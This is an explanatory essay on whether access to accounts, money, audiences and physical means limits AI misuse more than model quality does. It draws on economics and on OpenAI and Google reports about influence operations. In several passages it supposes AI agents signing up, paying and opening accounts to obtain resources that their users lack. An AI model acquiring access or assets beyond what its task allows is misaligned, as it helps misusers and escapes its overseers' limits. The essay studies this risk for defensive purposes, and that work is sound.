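# Access to accounts, money and physical means as a limit on AI misuse

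## What does an AI misuser need besides the model?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm, for instance through fraud, covert propaganda, hacking, repressive surveillance or help with weapons. This definition is close to the one in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), which also excludes accidents and incompetence. A model's output rarely does harm by itself. Someone has to read it, pay because of it or build what it describes, and to make that happen the misuser needs things the model does not provide.

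A person who wants to defraud strangers needs more than a model that writes perfect scam messages. Writing them costs almost nothing. By Anderljung and Hazell's figures, OpenAI charged only $0.002 for 750 words in 2023. But the person also needs a list of addresses, an email account that can send thousands of messages before the provider shuts it down, and a bank account that victims can pay into. Better wording would do little to get the messages delivered. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) point out in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* that mail filters check the sender and any link or attachment as well as the wording, and that browsers and operating systems have their own protections for a reader who clicks.

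Access to the model itself can be restricted. Many people use one through a website or an API, an interface that lets one program use another's service, usually with a secret key tied to a paying account. An account is a provider's record of a user, and it carries permissions that the provider can withdraw. Before opening one, the provider may run an identity check, often called KYC ("know your customer"). The scammer can avoid these controls, though not the need for a bank account, by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found misuse of such models harder to prevent and trace, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026).

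An AI agent might try to get the accounts, money or physical means that its user lacks. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment service. Whether agents can obtain what their users lack is the newer part of the subject.

### Complementary assets

Economists studied a version of the scammer's problem long before language models existed. In 1986 David Teece, who studies business strategy, asked why inventors so often fail to profit from inventions that work. By 1999 his paper was the most cited that the journal *Research Policy* had ever published, according to the *Publications* page of his website. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, begins with the CAT scanner. The British company EMI built the scanner on the research of its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield and introduced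 it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. In 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue.

EMI's scanner worked well, but it was far more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals normally ran, so buyers needed training and servicing, and EMI could supply neither. General Electric and Technicare could supply both, and once the scanner was on sale they could study it and copy its essential features.

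EMI lacked what Teece calls complementary assets, the capabilities besides know-how that a firm needs to profit from an invention, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service. These assets matter most when the know-how is easy to copy. A strong patent gives the inventor time to build or buy them. Without one, rivals soon have the invention too, and the profits tend to go to whoever controls the assets that are still scarce. Teece also classifies assets by their dependence on the invention. Generic assets, such as most of the equipment used to make running shoes, serve many purposes and are easy to get. Specialised assets depend on the invention, or the invention depends on them. Cospecialised assets and the invention depend on each other, as Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops that could service it did. Teece calls assets in fixed supply bottlenecks.

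For misuse, a complementary asset is anything other than the AI model that a misuse needs in order to cause harm. The parallel with Teece is closest where models are cheap and plentiful. If every scammer has the same fluent text, it gives nobody an edge, and the money goes to those with working bank accounts and senders that get past filters. Established fraud rings and state propaganda offices would probably also gain from a new model sooner than beginners, much as General Electric gained from the scanner, because they already have the other assets they need. The distinction between generic and specialised assets also applies. A fresh email address is generic, so a shortage of them will not hold anyone up for long, but an old social media account with real followers in one town is specialised and harder to replace.

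Unlike Teece's firms, which build their assets, buy them or contract for them, a misuser can also steal them. A hijacked account comes with its owner's name, history and friends, so a thief may easily gain an asset that takes an honest user years to build. Hired help, however, is riskier for a scammer than it was for EMI, because no court will enforce a scammer's contract with an accomplice. Underground marketplaces also now sell ready-made AI tools for attackers, according to a press release for the 2026 safety report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

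The comparison with misuse also breaks down when the asset is missing. EMI lost its profits, but patients still got their scans from General Electric's machines. Teece explains who collects the returns, but in misuse there may be no returns to collect, since a bank that refuses a scammer an account does not then run the scam itself.

### Who holds the assets

The table sorts the assets into eight groups. An actuator, in the seventh row, is anything that turns a digital command into a physical effect, such as a robot, a drone or a hired person.

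| Asset | Who controls it | Misuse that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution and audience | Social media platforms, email providers, telephone networks | Propaganda, mass phishing |
| Accounts and identities | Platforms, telephone companies, issuers of identity documents | Propaganda, fraud, and most attempts to get the other assets |
| Money and payment | Banks, card networks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Fraud, extortion, anything that requires purchases |
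| Computing power and model access | AI developers, cloud companies, chip sellers; nobody, once a user has downloaded an open-weight model | All AI misuse, in very different amounts |
| Data and sensors | Governments, telephone companies, camera owners, data sellers | Surveillance, choosing and researching targets |
| Materials and equipment | Chemical suppliers, gene-synthesis companies, laboratories | Chemical and biological weapons |
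| Actuators | Makers and owners of drones, robots and industrial machines | Physical attack |
| People | Employers, firms that sell influence campaigns, the recruits themselves | Anything that needs practical skill, a face or a pair of hands |

The items in these rows are harder for some misusers to get than for others. A police state already owns the cameras and the identity registers, so the software or the chips may be the hardest part for it to get. Anderljung and Hazell see this as part of the reason for the American export controls of October 2022 on AI chips for China. In their reading, the US government targeted computing power because it probably could not intervene at any later point.

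Some misuses require almost nothing listed in the table. To make a fake pornographic image of a real person, an abuser needs only a photograph and a personal computer, and the image harms the victim even if few people see it. A scam using a cloned voice can succeed with a single call to a frightened relative. Kapoor and Narayanan mention an elderly couple who paid 21,000 Canadian dollars because they believed their son needed money for legal fees. The caller didn't need an audience but still needed a way to receive the money.

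### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a sequence, the Misuse Chain, that begins with an actor who needs both AI and non-AI capabilities. The AI capabilities include the model and the computing power, data, algorithmic insights and talent needed to develop and run it. They call the others "AI-complementing capabilities", which is another name for complementary assets. In their best example, two researchers in 2021 set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000, some with a predicted lethality above that of the nerve agent VX. Anyone who wanted to poison people with one of these molecules would still have needed the ingredients and a way to make and spread it. The controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention concentrate on prohibited chemicals and their precursors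 more than on information about toxicity. For propaganda, the missing capability is a supply of accounts that look authentic, which platforms can make harder to get by asking for identity documents or charging a small subscription.

Once an actor has the capabilities and carries out the misuse, the harm still has to reach people. Propaganda does so when people see the posts, and a platform can limit the damage by slowing their spread or making automated posting harder. Others can then respond by punishing the culprit, compensating victims or changing the rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send the state of Idaho 1,001 comments on its Medicaid programme. The student needed almost nothing besides the model, because anyone can send officials comments through a public form. Officials took the comments seriously until the student revealed what they had done,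 and the federal government's own comment portal now has CAPTCHAs partly as a result.

The steps also affect one another. A model provider that can trace a text back to the user who requested it may not prevent the scam, but it gives police with a warrant a lead. Anderljung and Hazell call this "amending" the misuse.

A year later, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), with Anderljung as senior author, divided the chain into five steps: development of a capability, its diffusion, its use, an initial harm and the eventual impact. In the paper's phishing example, the initial harm is a break-in at an arms manufacturer, and the impact comes when a foreign state buys the stolen files and reproduces a weapon. Even that state may lack something it needs, since using documents often requires the implicit knowledge of the people who worked from them. A missing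 asset can therefore stop a misuse late, after the AI has done its part. The paper also proposes limiting "the user's or the AI system's access" to key resources and actuators, which allows for the possibility that the AI system acquires things itself. In the 2023 chain, an actor with an AI model had to acquire them.

### Where the claim came from

The idea that access, rather than content, sets the limit grew out of research on influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on six propaganda tasks. The model excelled at producing varied short messages on a theme. After survey respondents saw five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. Yet CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*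 (2021) advised defenders to focus on the infrastructure that spreads the messages, especially fake accounts, rather than on working out who or what wrote the text. It noted that GPT-3 does not help a campaign create that infrastructure, a point Global Government Forum reported at the time in *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn*.

Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, then drew up a list of what a propagandist needs. A model that writes realistic text has to exist, the propagandist has to have reliable access to it, there has to be infrastructure to distribute the output, and the audience has to be open to influence. They did not single out distribution as the scarce item. Their own cost estimate was about writing. Suppose a person can write $w$ posts an hour or review $r$ posts an hour, and a fraction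 $p$ of the model's posts is usable. If running the model costs next to nothing, it saves money whenever

$$\frac{r}{w} > \frac{1}{p}$$

If one in five of a model's posts is usable, a propagandist saves time by using the model as long as they can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is not a demanding condition. But this condition leaves out accounts and audience, so a campaign could easily meet it and still reach nobody new. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) also cites sceptics who doubted that there was much to save, because they thought that fabricated content was already extremely cheap or that a model's output would still need human curation.

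The claim took its familiar form in March 2023, after someone leaked Meta's language model LLaMA. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) credited Seth Lazar with the point that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations. They thought spam might be similar, because the spammer's hard task is to find the few people who will fall for it. They relied on a paper in which Cormac Herley argued that Nigerian scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. They backed away from Herley's argument in an update, after Jenna Burrell, who had spent years on research in the field, objected that the scammers' stories had become more plausible over time and that Herley had wrongly assumed scammers could easily transfer money from abroad. Her objection weakened their argument about spam, but it also pointed to another complementary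 asset, the means of payment.

They were fairly tentative at first. They wrote that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been public for years with no documented malicious use except in a research study, and that people should rethink the risk if no reports appeared in the next few months. They were firmer by June, when they wrote in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, a short summary of their longer essay, that "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it". Their main example was a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and a digital artist could have made a better one in ten minutes. It spread because the account that posted it had Twitter's blue check and because verified accounts with hundreds of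 thousands of followers shared it.

The example supports their view of what mattered in that hoax. It gives less support to the word "bottleneck", because they say verified status had become cheap and easy to get, and an input that anyone can buy cheaply does not limit misuse much. Writing and distribution are also harder to separate than the slogan implies. Goldstein and colleagues describe networks of automated accounts that were easy to detect because they all posted the same text. A model that varies the wording would help such accounts survive, and so improve distribution. *Disinformation with LLMs*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, likewise treated changes in how malicious content spreads as a growing concern in addition to the content itself.

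The claim originally covered disinformation and, more loosely, phishing and spam. Kapoor and Narayanan expressly excluded cloned-voice scams and fake intimate images, where they thought AI did add to the harm. They later broadened the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), arguing that the main defences against misuse in general, including biological weapons, belong downstream of the model. Other researchers dispute this conclusion.

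The first question is whether the claim was true. The answer may differ for propaganda, fraud, biology, surveillance and physical attack, since each draws on different rows of the table. The second question is whether AI agents make the claim false. The companies in the table's middle column designed most of their checks for human customers, and an agent that can sign up, pay and persuade would be asking them for the things its user lacks. The companion report on agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) begins its list of ten principles with least privilege (giving an agent no more access than its task requires) and traceable identity.

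## How can one tell which input is the binding constraint?

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits the amount of harm, so that more of any other input adds little or nothing. The claim that access limits AI misuse means that the binding constraint is accounts, money or some other complementary asset, rather than the quality of the models. Development economists face a similar problem in poor countries, where almost everything is in short supply and a government can afford to fix only some of it. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) sets out how to look for the shortage that holds growth back, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) applies the method to education.

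Average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, but incomes in many countries did not rise to match. By 2005 Thailand had only reached the level of schooling Ghana had in 2000, yet Thai incomes had boomed while Ghana's had stagnated. One explanation is that extra schooling does little where something else is scarcer. Another is that the schools taught very little. In six of ten countries in one comparison, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. An input can therefore look plentiful when it is scarce, as when a propagandist owns thousands of fake accounts that nobody follows.

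### Fixed proportions

Suppose a propaganda campaign has $M$ messages and $A$ accounts, and each account can publish $k$ posts before the platform closes it. Every post uses up one message and one of an account's turns, so the smaller supply sets the total:

$$\text{posts} = \min(M,\; A \times k)$$

A hypothetical campaign with 1,000,000 messages and 200 accounts that each last for 50 posts can publish only 10,000 posts. A model that wrote ten times as many messages would not raise that number, but another 200 accounts would double it. Accounts remain the binding constraint until the campaign has 20,000 of them, enough to post all million messages. Beyond that point, content is the binding constraint and additional accounts would go unused.

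Whether accounts are the binding constraint therefore depends on the size of the campaign and what it already owns. The formula also leaves out message quality. If more varied wording let each account last for 100 posts instead of 50, the original 200 accounts would publish 20,000 posts, the same number as if the campaign had bought 200 more accounts.

### Chains of steps

An email scam is more like a series of steps that must all succeed. The message has to be convincing, it has to get past the filters, and the scammer has to collect the money. The chance that one attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities of the three steps. The probabilities in this table are again invented.

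| Change | Convincing lure | Delivery | Collecting the money | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Perfect lure | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Better delivery | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Every step better by half | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.034 |

The lure already works half the time, so perfecting it can at most double the scammer's success. Delivery has far more room to improve because it fails nine times out of ten. But no step is binding in the strict sense, since a 10 per cent relative improvement in any of them raises overall success by 10 per cent, so talk of "one bottleneck" can mislead. In the last row, the success rate of each of the three steps rises by half. Filters still stop 85 per cent of the messages and most victims still don't pay, but about 3.4 times as many attempts succeed as before ($1.5^3 = 3.375$).

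Steps in a chain also make one another more valuable. Better delivery adds three percentage points to the scammer's success with the ordinary lure and six with the perfect one. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, similarly find that when the qualities of tasks in ordinary work multiply, automating one task changes the return to automating the others, and workers who keep the remaining bottleneck tasks can end up earning more. By the same logic, better lures should make a working bank account worth more to a scammer. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, also model production as a sequence of steps, some of which AI can carry out in sequence without a person in between, and also find that gains are not proportional to improvements in the AI.

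The multiplication is valid only if each probability describes the attempts that got past the earlier steps. If Cormac Herley is right that crude emails attract only the very gullible, more convincing emails will also draw in people who become suspicious before they pay, and the 0.2 probability of collecting the money will fall. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) raise a similar objection to a universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access. They argue that how much each matters depends on the route to harm.

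Cheap text helps a scammer much more in a chain than under fixed proportions. In a chain, a filter might stop nine messages in ten however many arrive, and the scammer can make up for it by sending ten times as many. Under fixed proportions, the provider might close the account after a thousand messages, and any extra ones are never sent. Real scammers face both filters and account closures.

### Shadow prices and substitutes

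The shadow price of an input is the value of having one more unit of it, whether or not anyone sells it. In the invented campaign, one more account allows 50 more posts, while one more message allows none. If a client pays a cent per post, the propagandist should be willing to pay up to 50 cents for an account. Past 20,000 accounts, messages become the binding constraint, so one more message is worth a cent and one more account is worth nothing.

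A high shadow price gives people a reason to look for a substitute. The elasticity of substitution measures how far they switch from one input to another when the relative price changes. If accounts become 10 per cent more expensive relative to text and campaigns respond by using 5 per cent fewer accounts per message, the elasticity is about 0.5. If the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, the elasticity is zero, because no amount of text can replace an account. Inputs with an elasticity below one are complements here, meaning that a shortage of either is hard to get around.

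Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the whole economy as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of substitution below one), which they call "weak links". Even unlimited output from most tasks leaves total output finite, because the remaining tasks limit it. In their simulation, the acceleration in growth from automation adds only 4 per cent to American output by 2040. Within a single task, however, machines and workers can replace each other freely, and firms use whichever is cheaper. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, American private business would have had essentially no productivity growth from then to 2023. These figures are preliminary and rest on ChatGPT's estimates of how much work firms had automated.

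As long as only people can open accounts, accounts remain a complement to the model, and a better model doesn't relieve a shortage of them. Once an AI agent can open accounts, model capability can supply them. In the invented campaign, an agent that opened 100 lasting accounts a day would need 198 days to go from 200 accounts to 20,000, the point at which content becomes the binding constraint. Switching to an agent may make little difference at first. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Likewise, even if an agent at first opens accounts only as cheaply as a human supplier, the cost of accounts can then fall as models improve.

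Several recent threat models separate what an attacker has from what the AI can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists "operational infrastructure" as one of six attributes of an attacker, alongside technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, money and time. The four levels of infrastructure are things anyone can get, restricted resources that someone else controls, the attacker's own facilities, and large-scale facilities. A small extremist cell might have little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and patience. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat external access as a separate variable, because the same model can be harmless in an isolated test and dangerous with tools. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a risk model from SaferAI, distinguishes the attacker, the target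 and the events that lead to harm.

AI developers have begun to do something similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety policy, which allows the company to consider whether an attacker could get computers, restricted materials or laboratory facilities. The company adds that money may become less of a barrier as costs fall. Zhang's definition accounts less well for such change, since it covers assets an attacker already has, not those they could acquire with more resources. An attacker whose agent could rent servers or open accounts might start at the lowest level and then move up.

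### Market prices

Four kinds of evidence can help show which input binds: market prices, uplift trials, the effects of takedowns and new rules, and records of real cases. Prices are the most direct, because people should pay a premium for whatever is scarcest. If accounts and text are complements, campaigns should also spend a larger share of their budgets on accounts when text gets cheaper. The test works best where researchers can observe a market, as they can for SMS verification, in which a code sent by text message confirms a new account. It works badly for laboratory access, because nobody would knowingly rent a laboratory to a poisoner.

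Santos and Hani use wages in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, to show how prices can help identify a binding constraint. Workers there had 2.2 fewer years of schooling on average than other Mexicans in 2010. People in Chiapas also earned 35.8 per cent less than people elsewhere with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, and differences in school quality did not explain the gap. If schooling were the binding constraint, employers would be expected to pay extra for educated workers, so the constraint was probably something else.

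A low price for fake accounts is also ambiguous. It may mean that accounts are plentiful, that campaigns lack an audience and so want few accounts, or that the accounts are so poor that platforms close them within hours. Market prices can also differ from shadow prices for the reason Santos and Hani give for electricity, which looks cheap under a subsidised tariff even though the power keeps going out. Illegal markets add other distortions, since the advertised price of a bank account leaves out the risk that the seller is a cheat or a police officer.

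### Uplift trials

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to make harmful uplift a standard safety metric. In a typical trial, researchers randomly give some participants a model, leave the others with the internet, and compare the two groups' performance on the same task.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their results vary widely. In a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, those with a model did no better than those with only the web. OpenAI's 2024 trial with 50 experts and 50 students found at most a mild effect. Another controlled trial reported that participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.7 times as well with Claude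 Sonnet 4. In a computer-based study in 2026, 57 novices were about four times as accurate with models. But when Anthropic tested eight people in a laboratory, it found no evidence of uplift.

The models improved over those years, which explains some of the spread, but the tasks also differed. A trial in which participants only write a plan measures the planning step and leaves out materials and equipment. Fourfold uplift at that step could quadruple the harm if the later steps have fixed probabilities of success, or make no difference if the attacker cannot get a laboratory. To find out which input binds, researchers would have to give some participants the model, some better equipment, some both and some neither. If the model helped only those with better equipment, that would be good evidence that equipment was the binding constraint.

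*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run such trials or were running them, and who described many problems. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals with different motives. They usually test one route to a harm, and a null result there is not evidence about the others. Participants in the control group can easily cheat by using a chatbot, which would make the model look less useful than it is. The developer may also change the model during the trial. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity trial noticed more refusals from what was supposedly the same model.

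Results also go out of date quickly, because people get better at using AI even when the model stays the same. Another interviewee suspected that a complete novice might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of practice. A study that found no uplift last year is therefore weak evidence that a physical asset is the binding constraint this year.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study, argues that researchers should describe how AI changes what participants do instead of testing for uplift as a yes-or-no effect. Such a description may be better for locating the binding constraint, because it can record whether people got stuck on the instructions, the equipment or their own manual skill. It would be a poor basis for a number in a safety policy.

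### Takedowns and new rules

If an input is the binding constraint, taking some of it away should reduce the harm. In the invented campaign, closing 100 of the 200 accounts would cut output from 10,000 posts to 5,000. The same closures would barely affect a campaign with 30,000 accounts and a million messages. Takedowns and new identity rules therefore serve as experiments under the misuser's real conditions, which a trial with students cannot reproduce. The release of a new model is also an experiment, but it adds an input instead of removing one. Narayanan and Kapoor treated the LLaMA leak that way.

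The speed of recovery matters as much as the initial drop. If the campaign is back to 10,000 posts within a week, accounts were binding that week but were easy to replace. If it never recovers, accounts may be the reason, or the takedown may have wiped out its following or frightened off its staff. A takedown that has no effect doesn't prove that accounts are plentiful everywhere, since the campaign may have kept spares.

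Misusers also move between platforms, so a rule that halves fraud on one may increase it on another. A study of the first platform alone would count the rule as a success. Comparisons help when a rule starts in one country before another, or when a company introduces a product in stages. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended staged introductions as a way to gather evidence with little extra effort, because companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once. These comparisons work best when the order of introduction is unrelated to the amount of misuse. However, platforms tend to tighten rules where abuse is already rising, which can make a useful rule look useless.

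### Records of real cases

Police files, company reports and news stories describe what misusers did, including how they got around shortages. Santos and Hani count such workarounds as a sign that a constraint binds. If propagandists steal accounts or pay strangers to post for them, they probably can't get enough accounts in easier ways. Another sign is which activities thrive. Hausmann and his co-authors illustrate this with camels and hippos. A desert has camels rather than hippos because camels need little water. Similarly, if accounts are scarce, misuses that need few of them, such as cloned-voice calls to relatives, should do better than those that need thousands.

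The records over-represent operations that someone caught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 campaigns. Eighty have bad accounts and reach nobody, and platforms catch half of them. The other 20 have good accounts and large audiences, and platforms catch only one. The public record would contain 41 campaigns, of which 40 failed. A reader would conclude that about 98 per cent of campaigns reach nobody, when the true figure is 80 per cent, and would miss nearly all the harm.

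Collecting more cases in the same way would not fix this. Zhang notes that standard cybersecurity frameworks such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, describe behaviour that defenders have already observed. AI companies see the people who use their services, but not those who run an open-weight model at home.

Records of known cases also omit people who gave up. Someone who wanted to make a poison and had a plan from a chatbot, but could not get the ingredients, may never appear in any file, even though access is what stopped them. Omitting such people makes access look like a weaker constraint, and omitting skilled campaigns has the opposite effect. There is no general way to tell which error is larger, so a count of known cases can't show whether access is the binding constraint without some estimate of how many cases escaped notice.

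### What would refute the claim

The claim that an asset is the binding constraint would be false in a given domain if better models greatly increased the harm while misusers' access to that asset stayed the same. A small increase would not disprove the claim, because every step in a chain has some effect on the harm. The increase would have to be comparable to the one that more of the asset would have caused.

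Different findings would count against the claim that access limits misuse in each domain, and each would count only in its own. For propaganda, the finding would be that campaigns reach far more people with the same accounts and followers after adopting a better model. For fraud, it would be that losses rise steeply although criminals have become no better at delivering messages or receiving money. In biology, it would be that novices with a model succeed at practical work where others with the same equipment and training fail. For surveillance, it would be that a government identifies many more of its opponents from the cameras and records it already had. For physical attacks, it would be that attackers do much more damage with the same drones or recruits.

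The claim would also be wrong about which asset is the constraint if accounts became cheap and plentiful but propaganda reached no more people. Accounts would then not be the constraint, though an audience still might be.

AI agents complicate both tests. If an agent opened the accounts itself, a better model would increase the harm even though accounts were still the binding constraint. The constraint would then no longer be a reason to worry less about better models.

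## Does reach limit influence operations more than content does?

Reach is the number of people who see a message, and an influence operation has to complete several steps to get it. Someone chooses a story and writes it in the audience's language. Accounts that seem to belong to ordinary people, news outlets or experts then post it. The platform's ranking system shows the post to some users, a few of them read it, and fewer still pass it on. If anyone changes their mind, it happens after all these steps.

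AI has made the early steps much easier. Operators use language models to write and translate posts, draw logos and invent biographies for fake people. They also use them for office work, such as status reports for their superiors. AI can supply some of the reaction too. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that a Chinese operation, which OpenAI named "Sneer Review", used ChatGPT to write both posts and the replies to them.

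Influence operations find it harder to reach real readers than to produce content. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, said a campaign will struggle without a credible way to put its content in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI reported the same week, in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), that its services had not significantly increased the audiences of the operations it had caught.

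### The price of a post

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Micah Musser estimated how much a model saves on writing. News reports about Russian troll farms suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which works out at an average of 44 cents for a post by a human. A model cost about one cent a post. If an operator first spends $F$ dollars on getting a model to work, it pays for itself after

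$$\frac{F}{0.44 - 0.01} \approx 2.33F$$

posts. A model that costs $10,000 to set up therefore pays for itself after about 23,000 posts. If people check the posts before they go out, the saving is smaller, at most about 70 per cent.

Musser left out the cost of maintaining fake accounts and finding places to post, and acknowledged that some operations may spend more on these than on content. At Musser's averages, 50,000 posts would cost $22,000 to write by hand and $500 with a model. A government that pays hundreds of people to post can easily afford either, and an even cheaper model would save it at most another $500.

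Musser also thought the comparison understated a model's value, because price per post doesn't account for varied wording, which makes accounts harder to detect.

### One prompt, six accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an operation, named "Fish Food" by the company, that comes close to a natural experiment on reach. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to people linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and investigators later found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write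 the text.

The larger account had roughly 700 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. So a popular account may get more views than its followers alone would provide, perhaps because followers share its posts or because X's ranking system favours it.

Six tweets are a small sample, though, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random, so the operators could have given their best line to their biggest account. Some of the views may also be fake. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fake celebrity videos before the American midterm elections.

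The comparison also keeps the writer the same and changes only the account. It is good evidence that followers matter, but it can't show whether a human writer would have done better from the same six accounts. It doesn't explain how the larger account won its 600,000 followers either. If that took years of posts that people wanted to read, then the account's reach came from its earlier content.

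### Large staffs, small audiences

The February report also covers a far bigger Chinese effort. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics. According to the user, 300 people worked on them in a single province. OpenAI estimated that the whole effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One status report recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3 per cent, got more than 300 shares or comments.

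One campaign targeted Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help plan it in October 2025, and the operators apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI later found their hashtag on several sites, but none of the YouTube videos had more than four views, and the most popular meme had 108 views on the art site Pixiv. The ChatGPT user recorded that platforms had closed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Because of these closures, OpenAI probably missed some posts, and the accounts had little time to attract an audience.

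OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) followed in June, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) followed in August. OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, a Brookings ranking that measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its first platform and community. An operation can therefore rank fairly high with few readers.

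| Operation and month of OpenAI's report | Purpose | Reach that OpenAI found | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fish Food", February | Support Russia, criticise Ukraine and the West | 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | Top of 3 |
| "Trolling Stone", February | Defend an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; articles on Argentine news sites | Low 4 |
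| "No Bell", February | Praise Russia and criticise the West in Africa | One page with 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs", June | Criticise American data centres and tariffs | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August | Promote a fake think tank friendly to Russia | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |

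The people behind the data-centre campaign probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They too had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which show what they thought they lacked. They planned to create believable everyday personas, have the accounts interact with one another, test which topics drew readers, buy Facebook advertisements and keep backup accounts in case the platform closed the first ones. They treated the writing as the easy part. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically.

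Google came to a similar view in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used AI for research, political satire and programming, and concludes that "none of these attempts have created breakthrough capabilities for IO [information operations] campaigns". Google's analysts had not found the generated material in circulation, so the finding is better evidence of what operators asked for than of how many people they reached. They did find videos from a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that apparently used cloned voices to impersonate real journalists.

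The table includes only known cases, so it probably under-represents successful campaigns. The Chinese teams also claimed to use the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen, and OpenAI and Google could easily miss an operation that used only those models.

### Borrowed audiences

Two of the operations did better by getting their material into other people's publications. The "No Bell" user produced long articles that African news sites published, many of them under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline and no credible evidence that Godsin exists. Publication gave the operation access to the newspapers' existing readers, which mattered because its own Facebook pages had few followers.

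Good writing probably helps more with getting articles into news outlets than it does on social media, because an editor may read an article before deciding whether to publish it. The user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to leave out dashes, which might suggest that a machine wrote the text. A better model could therefore have gained the operation more readers even without new followers. But OpenAI couldn't confirm why the Argentine outlets in the "Trolling Stone" case accepted the articles, so personal contacts or payment may have mattered more than the writing.

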